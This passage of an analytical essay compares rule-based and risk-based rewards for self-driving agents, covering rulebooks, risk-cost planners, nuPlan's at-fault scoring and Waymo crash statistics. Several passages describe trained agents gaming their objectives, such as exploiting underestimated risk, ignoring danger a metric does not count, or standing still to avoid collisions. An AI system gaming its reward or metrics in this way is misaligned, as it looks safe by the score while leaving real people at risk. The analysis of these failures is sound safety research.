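Compared with the second reward, the risk term reduced collisions but made the car leave the road more often. The share of runs in which it left the road rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, equal to 38% to 54% of the fall in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. On a real street, the space beyond the road edge may be a pavement with people on it. Even so, more runs reached the goal with the risk term than with either of the other rewards.

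All three cars also drove poorly by ordinary standards. The best one crashed in about a fifth of its runs in the lightest traffic, at an average speed of about 8 mph. The collision rates were published without their spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much retraining would change them.

The experiment is often relevant to the choice between rules and risk, but it doesn't compare a full set of rules with a measure of risk. The reward covered very few rules. It left out yielding, which matters most at a junction without signals, and the red-light rule didn't apply there. A reward that included right of way might have prevented many of the collisions without any risk term.

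The risk term measures closeness. It leaves out the probability of a collision, the injuries a collision would cause, and anyone the sensors cannot see. A penalty that grows as the car moves further inside an RSS distance could equally be called a graded penalty for breaking a safe-distance rule. The results are good evidence for giving an agent feedback before an impact, but weaker evidence that the feedback has to measure risk.

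### Risk as a limit on what the agent may do

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) comes closer to treating risk as probability times harm. Its agent, EthicAR, maximizes a reward for speed, progress, smoothness and arrival, with penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It must also keep a separate risk cost below a limit. During training, a multiplier on that cost rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit.

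The program predicts where each nearby road user will be and calculates the probability of a collision if the car follows its planned trajectory. It multiplies this probability by an estimate of harm, which rises with the change in speed that the collision would cause to that person or vehicle. This change depends on mass. In an invented example, if a 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 mph hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the formula gives a change of about 19 mph for the cyclist and 1 mph for the car.

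The cost combines the average risk to everyone involved, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Li and Okhrin call the agent trained with this cost the ethical version. They also trained a "selfish" version that counts only the risk to the ego vehicle, and a standard version with no risk cost.

Risky moments were rare in the training data, so the risk term was close to zero most of the time. The program therefore replayed the most informative moments more often. Training used 1,300 scenarios from real traffic recorded by Waymo, and testing used 75 others.

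| Version (strictest limit where one applies) | Average risk to others | Average risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard one. Its risk to itself was also lower than the selfish version's, except at the loosest limit, where it was higher. The training design also mattered. The risk to others was 0.158 in a simpler agent that subtracted the same ethical cost from the reward without setting a limit. It was 0.165 at the strictest limit when training left out the extra replay of informative moments.

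Li and Okhrin grade the agents with the same risk formula that trained them, and they don't report collision rates. If the formula underestimates some danger, both the training and the test will too. Counting collisions independently of the formula would be a better check, though 75 scenarios might produce too few collisions to compare the versions reliably.

In two of the four situations described in detail, the standard version crashed although it had the right of way. In one, a car turned right from a side road into its path, and in the other, an oncoming car turned left across it. The ethical version slowed down and let the other car go in both cases. A right-of-way rule for the ego vehicle would not have prevented these collisions, because the other driver had the duty to yield.

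Four selected examples can illustrate a difference but not measure it. The standard version also had no traffic rules in its reward, so the study only compares rewards with and without a risk term. It does not show how an agent with a good set of rules in its reward would have done.

### Rules in order of priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, developed rulebooks, the ranked sets of rules described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less.

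Designers can give two rules equal priority or leave their order open, as *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also explains. nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

Fully compliant trajectories remain tied even when the rules are ranked. Censi and colleagues prove that two trajectories are equivalent exactly when they have the same violation score on every rule. Two fully compliant trajectories both score zero on every rule, so the rulebook ranks the one at 17 mph and the one at 25 mph equally.

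A rule can, however, refer directly to harm. One of their examples scores a trajectory by the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. This is better than a plain ban on collisions because it gives a car that cannot avoid a crash a reason to brake. But the rule scores an outcome in which everybody's movements are already known. If no child runs out, the energy is zero at either speed. To compare the speeds beforehand, the planner would have to average over the possible outcomes, and the average energy transferred is a measure of risk. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this combination of rulebooks and risk.

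The order of priority can also work against safety. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second (21 mph) when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving slowly towards the car, which could not brake in time to avoid them.

When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. This crash happened at a higher speed, but the choice protects the company from liability and may be fairer to the driver in the opposite lane, who had done nothing wrong.

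### Fault in planning benchmarks

Researchers compare planners on shared tests, some of which count only collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault. One of the best known tests is nuPlan, which draws on about 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its first description, *NuPlan* (2021), listed the rate of collisions with other road users under "traffic rule violation". The main collision measure in the later version, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), counts only at-fault collisions.

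The score for a run is a weighted average multiplied by several factors that can reduce it to zero. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) gives the weights as 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that makes 90% of the expected progress and does everything else perfectly gets (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.97. The collision factor then applies:

| What happens in the run | Factor | Final score in the example |
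|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| Several at-fault collisions with objects such as cones | 0 | 0 |
| One at-fault collision with an object | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Collision for which the car is not at fault | 1 | 0.97 |

Researchers still use this measure, for example in *ASSCG* (2026). NAVSIM, a newer benchmark that evaluates short planned trajectories on recorded scenes, also multiplies its score by a factor for at-fault collisions.

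The restriction makes sense because, in some tests, the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. If the planner drives more slowly than the original human did, the recorded car behind may hit it, and counting that collision would penalize the planner for a defect of the simulation.

The test for fault is much cruder than a court's. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) counts the ego vehicle as at fault if it hits something stationary or the contact is at its front or sides. On that definition, the Waymo taxi on Venice Boulevard would have been at fault, because the car that crossed the centre line hit the taxi's front left corner. A car that brakes sharply for no reason and gets hit from behind would not be at fault.

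An agent tuned to the score can therefore ignore the danger it creates for drivers behind it, with only a small loss of comfort. It also has little reason to leave room for other people's mistakes if the resulting collision would count as their fault. The time-to-collision score may reflect some of that danger, but it makes up only 5 of the 16 points. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate that includes every run with a score above zero, so a run in which someone hits the car from behind can count as a success.

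Severity has little influence on the score either. According to *LLM-Assist* (2024), nuPlan's collision measure records the energy of an impact, but any at-fault collision with a person gives a score of zero, whether the car was travelling at 5 mph or 30 mph. Braking therefore doesn't improve the score of an agent that cannot avoid the collision. The benchmark also excludes road users involved in a collision from its later measurements.

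Other studies count every crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, reports the share of runs that end without any collision. Counting every crash gives an agent a reason to avoid being hit as well as hitting others, provided the simulated drivers around it react as real ones would.

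## Can risk be measured well enough to serve as the reward?

Software can estimate a trajectory's risk fast enough for planning and training, and several research systems use it this way. The accuracy of these estimates is much less certain. Serious injuries are rare, so there is little data to check the estimates against, and some inputs, such as the chance that a hidden child runs into the road, are guesses.

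### Estimating the risk of one trajectory

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out a procedure that later work has adopted. Their program generates many candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. For each road user it has detected, a neural network predicts the most likely path and places a bell curve around each predicted position, wider where the prediction is less certain. The collision probability at a given moment is the share of that curve that would put the road user in contact with the ego vehicle.

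The program then estimates harm from Δv, the change in speed that a collision would cause to the victim. An injury curve converts Δv into the probability of a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ set where the curve rises and how steeply, and c_area depends on the point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to a sample of US crash reports, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age and gender on ethical grounds, so the curve cannot reflect the greater frailty of an 80-year-old.

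Collision probability times H gives the risk at one moment. Adding the risks at successive moments would count some collisions more than once, because a pedestrian who is in the way now is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the collision probability is 1%, 2% and 1% at three successive moments, the sum is 4%, but all three figures may describe the same collision. Geisslinger and colleagues keep only the highest value, which is 2% here. This underestimates the risk if the three figures describe different ways the pedestrian might step out, because the true total is then close to 4%.

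In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) calculate the average severity over all the positions, headings and speeds that the other party might have. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, which lets them give a side impact a different severity from a rear-end one. The circles extend slightly beyond the bodywork, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of a collision. It also treats errors in position and speed as unrelated, although a driver who brakes later than predicted will be both further ahead and moving faster than predicted.

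### The child behind the van

These methods assign no risk to a child the car has not detected, because the network cannot predict a path for her. The designer has to add an assumed chance that somebody will appear.

Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of a car in 1 of every 50,000 passes of a parked van, the invented rate used earlier. A 30 kg child hit by a 1,500 kg car changes speed by 98% of the impact speed. The table uses the earlier stopping calculation and an injury curve with invented constants (c₀ = 4.5, c₁ = 0.15 per mph, no term for the point of impact). The time lost is for 40 metres of road beside the van.

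| Speed past the van | Impact speed | Chance of serious injury if she appears | Serious injuries per million passes | Time lost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 20% | 4.0 | none |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 6% | 1.2 | 0.9 s |
| 17 mph | no collision | 0% | 0 | 1.7 s |

Slowing from 25 to 17 mph adds about 120 hours to drivers' travel time for each serious injury it prevents. The drop from 25 to 20 mph adds only about 90 hours per injury prevented, while the further drop from 20 to 17 mph adds about 180.

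The result is proportional to the assumed chance of appearance:

| Assumed chance that a child appears | Serious injuries per million passes at 25 mph | Hours lost per serious injury prevented at 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 40 | 12 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.4 | 1,200 |

A designer who would accept 500 hours of delay to prevent one serious injury would choose 17 mph in the first two cases and 25 mph in the third. The two speeds are equally good when the chance is about 1 in 210,000. If the true chance is 1 in 50,000, an estimate five times too low is enough to change the choice from 17 mph to 25 mph.

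A large fleet could measure this chance, at least on average. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, cars that passed a million vans would meet about 20 children, enough to place the rate between roughly 1 in 82,000 and 1 in 32,000. But the planner needs the rate for one street outside one school at the end of the school day, and measuring that would take far more driving.

People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about the best trajectory. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* compares several ways of reducing the possible outcomes to one number, including the average and the worst case, and finds that the ranking of trajectories depends on the choice. One option it considers is capping the probability of a collision at 1 in 1,000. That cap would allow 25 mph past the ordinary van and even past the ice-cream van, where the invented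 rate was exactly 1 in 1,000. A planner that used only the worst case would reject 25 mph past every van.

### Planners that minimize or cap risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner both limits risk and penalizes it. The planner may exceed a maximum acceptable risk only when no available trajectory stays below it, and it then ignores comfort and progress until it finds an acceptable trajectory again. Among acceptable trajectories, it weighs progress and comfort against a risk penalty like the one Li and Okhrin later used to train an agent. Unlike theirs, the planner's penalty includes a term that gives somewhat less weight, but always some, to the risk to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

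They compared this "ethical" planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish planner that counted only the risk to its own vehicle and a standard one that ignored risk. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the term for responsibility. In the 100 riskiest moments for each group, both risk-based planners had lower estimated risks than the standard one. The ethical planner imposed much less risk on others than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own vehicle was similar.

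The simulated crashes supported only part of this. Other road users suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners, although the estimates had favoured the ethical one. Geisslinger and colleagues blame inaccurate risk modelling and the small number of crashes. If they are right, even 2,000 scenarios, some designed to be dangerous, were too few to check the estimates.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that such planners assess risk only from the ego vehicle's perspective. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate correctly that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may move over. Their planner therefore also estimates how well each road user can predict what the ego vehicle will do.

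The researchers tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios. The version that balanced everyone's risk reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3% compared with a version that minimized only the ego vehicle's risk, but it raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7%. A third version ignored the ego vehicle's risk and produced the highest total risk cost. The researchers calculated all these figures with the planner's own formula. They also set by hand how well others could predict the car's behavior, because hardly any models of this exist yet.

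*RiskWorld* (2026) predicts how the risk around the car will develop and uses the prediction to adjust the planned path. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, its planned paths would have led to a collision within three seconds in 0.14% of cases, compared with 0.16% for each of two recent planners, DiffusionDrive and ResWorld. The difference is 2 cases in 10,000, which is too small to tell us much about the value of a risk estimate.

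When collision rates are this low, they barely distinguish one planner from another. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for trajectories that end without contact. The score starts from the time a driver would need to react and brake. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, this is about 2.1 seconds for a car closing at 25 mph, plus an allowance for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust the typical requirement for the situation, but only to between half and double the formula's value. The score rises as a trajectory comes closer to an unsafe state or stays near one for longer.

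Luo and colleagues report that their score matches recorded collisions better than earlier measures of this kind. Calculating it requires knowing what everybody did next, so a car cannot use it while driving, though a training program could calculate it after each simulated run. But the score only covers encounters that take place, so if no child runs out from behind the van, there is nothing to score at either speed.

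### Where estimates fail, and whether rules do better

Most of the error probably comes from the predictions. Geisslinger and colleagues modelled uncertainty about what other road users will do, but not about whether the sensors have detected them correctly. Li and Okhrin used a prediction network only for vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, they added random noise to the true recorded path, which gave their risk formula better information than a real car would have.

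Checking risk estimates against real crashes takes a lot of driving. *TeraSim* (2025) gives the average human crash rate as 1.86 per million miles, or about one crash every 540,000 miles, and few of those crashes cause serious injuries. Simulators produce crashes faster. In *TeraSim*'s test, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source autopilot, crashed about once every 240 miles. But a risk model tuned to those crashes would learn how simulated road users behave, which may differ from how real ones do.

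An agent trained on estimated risk will also tend to exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose 100 trajectories are equally dangerous, and a model's risk estimates are scattered around the true value. A planner that picks the trajectory with the lowest estimate will pick one whose risk is underestimated. Training repeats this selection many thousands of times.

Li and Okhrin's formula has a gap that an agent could exploit. It sets the collision probability to zero unless the car would overlap with the other road user's most likely position, so passing 10 centimetres from a pedestrian's predicted position counts as free of risk. Their agent doesn't seem to have learned to exploit this. In one example it stayed behind a cyclist, while the agent trained without a risk cost squeezed past.

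Luo and colleagues mention a cruder case, similar to the parked car in the previous section. In Waymo's contest for simulated road users, a policy that never moves gets a collision rate of zero.

| Fault | In estimated risk | In rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on predictions | affects nearly every estimate | absent from a speed limit; present in safe distances, which assume how hard others will brake |
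| Too few severe crashes for checking | affects probabilities and injury curves | affects the choice of limits and distances, but not the check for compliance |
| Missing hazards | count as zero risk | count as no violation |
| Exploitation by a trained agent | trajectories whose risk the model underestimates | trajectories that are lawful but dangerous |

Rules have the practical advantage of being easier to inspect than a prediction network. An engineer can read a speed rule and see that it ignores parked vans, whereas an error in the network may show up only when the car behaves strangely.

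### What the crash record of a fleet can show

An estimated risk is a forecast for one trajectory, so it is not interchangeable with a crash rate, which is the number of past crashes divided by the miles driven. Li and Okhrin report a risk to others of 0.398 for their standard agent, but this does not mean that the agent hits somebody in 40% of its trips.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, is the largest peer-reviewed comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers so far, covering 56.7 million miles. According to a summary on the website Human Progress, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with a reported injury than human drivers in the same areas. They also had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists, and 93% fewer single-vehicle crashes. An earlier comparison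 at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

Newer research by IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion, finding 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

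Comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers depend on which human drivers are chosen. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. They also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car looks safer than the average car because it has automatic emergency brakes, even though its self-driving software makes it slightly less safe.

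An insurance study of Waymo partly addresses this concern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the study, which covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance, so better brakes explain little of the difference.

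The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one death per 74 million miles. At the usual 95% confidence level, a fleet that drove 56.7 million miles without a death could still have a true death rate almost four times the average. It would need to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show that it was better than average. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, and its software has changed during that time.

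Crashes are also far too rare to train with. Suppose an agent drives as safely as an average person, at 30 mph, and makes ten decisions a second. It would crash about once in 650 million decisions, and the crash would not show which decision caused it.

The rate is more useful as a check on a risk-based reward. If the estimates for a fleet's trips add up to 10 injuries and 30 people are hurt, the model underestimates the risk. A matching total is less informative, since a model could overestimate the risk on motorways and underestimate it beside parked vans. Separate rates for each type of crash would reveal some of these errors. None of these rates can reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet, such as a faulty update that reaches every car at once.

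### Why keep rules as well?

Suppose two cars, each with software that minimizes risk, arrive at a narrow junction together. One can go safely only if the other waits. If the programs are identical and the situation is symmetrical, both wait or both go. If each goes at random half the time, both go in a quarter of cases and both wait in another quarter. A rule that gives priority to the car on the right removes the problem, even if the risks to the two cars are equal.

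Traffic rules also improve the risk estimates. A prediction network can predict that a driver will stop at a red light because nearly all drivers do. Geisslinger and colleagues describe traffic rules as the basis for people to rely on each other, and use the rules to decide who is responsible for a possible collision.

Being predictable can benefit the car too. In one scenario from Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car had to merge into a line of traffic. The planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict the car well, but otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger gap further back. Obeying the rules is one way for a car to become easier to predict, although the study varied predictability directly and didn't test this.

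An agent trained on estimated risk alone would probably learn to roll through stop signs. At an empty junction at night, a full stop takes a few seconds, and the estimated risk of not stopping is close to zero. The estimate is wrong whenever the sensors have missed a cyclist, and a full stop gives them more time to detect the cyclist. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in 2022 because they did not stop fully at stop signs. Koopman and Widen argue that manufacturers who find a traffic law too strict should ask the government to change it and obey it in the meantime.

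### What a net risk figure hides

Koopman and Widen mainly object to judging automated vehicles by their total harm. A low total can hide a shift of risk onto a vulnerable group, as in the earlier example of child pedestrians.

A good overall safety record can also be used to excuse negligence. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A human driver with a perfect 40-year record is still liable if he runs a red light and hits someone. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses while the fleet's injury rate was well below that of human drivers, which makes the worry less hypothetical.

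The best-known reply is that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Koopman and Widen trace it to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularized the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year (an invented round number), replacing every driver with such a system would save 4,000 people a year. Holding it back because some of the other 36,000 deaths would involve negligent software would let those 4,000 people die.

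That argument is strong if the 10% is real and the only choice is to deploy or wait. Koopman and Widen doubt that the 10% is real, because establishing a difference in deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles. There are also often other choices besides deploying and waiting. A company that discovers its cars pass school buses can fix the software or keep the cars off those streets at school times, without withdrawing the whole fleet.

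A designer who wants to use risk as a reward can better answer the complaint about vulnerable groups by not relying on a single total. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already penalizes unequal risks and the worst possible harm, and a designer could add a separate cap on risk to pedestrians or children. Researchers can also split fleet results by group. The 92% and 82% reductions for pedestrians and cyclists are evidence that Waymo has not shifted risk onto either group as a whole, though risk could still have increased for a smaller group, such as children near school buses.

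Counting risk separately for different groups does not answer the complaint about negligence. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction adds almost nothing to anyone's estimated risk, so to prevent this the designer has to include the red-light rule itself.
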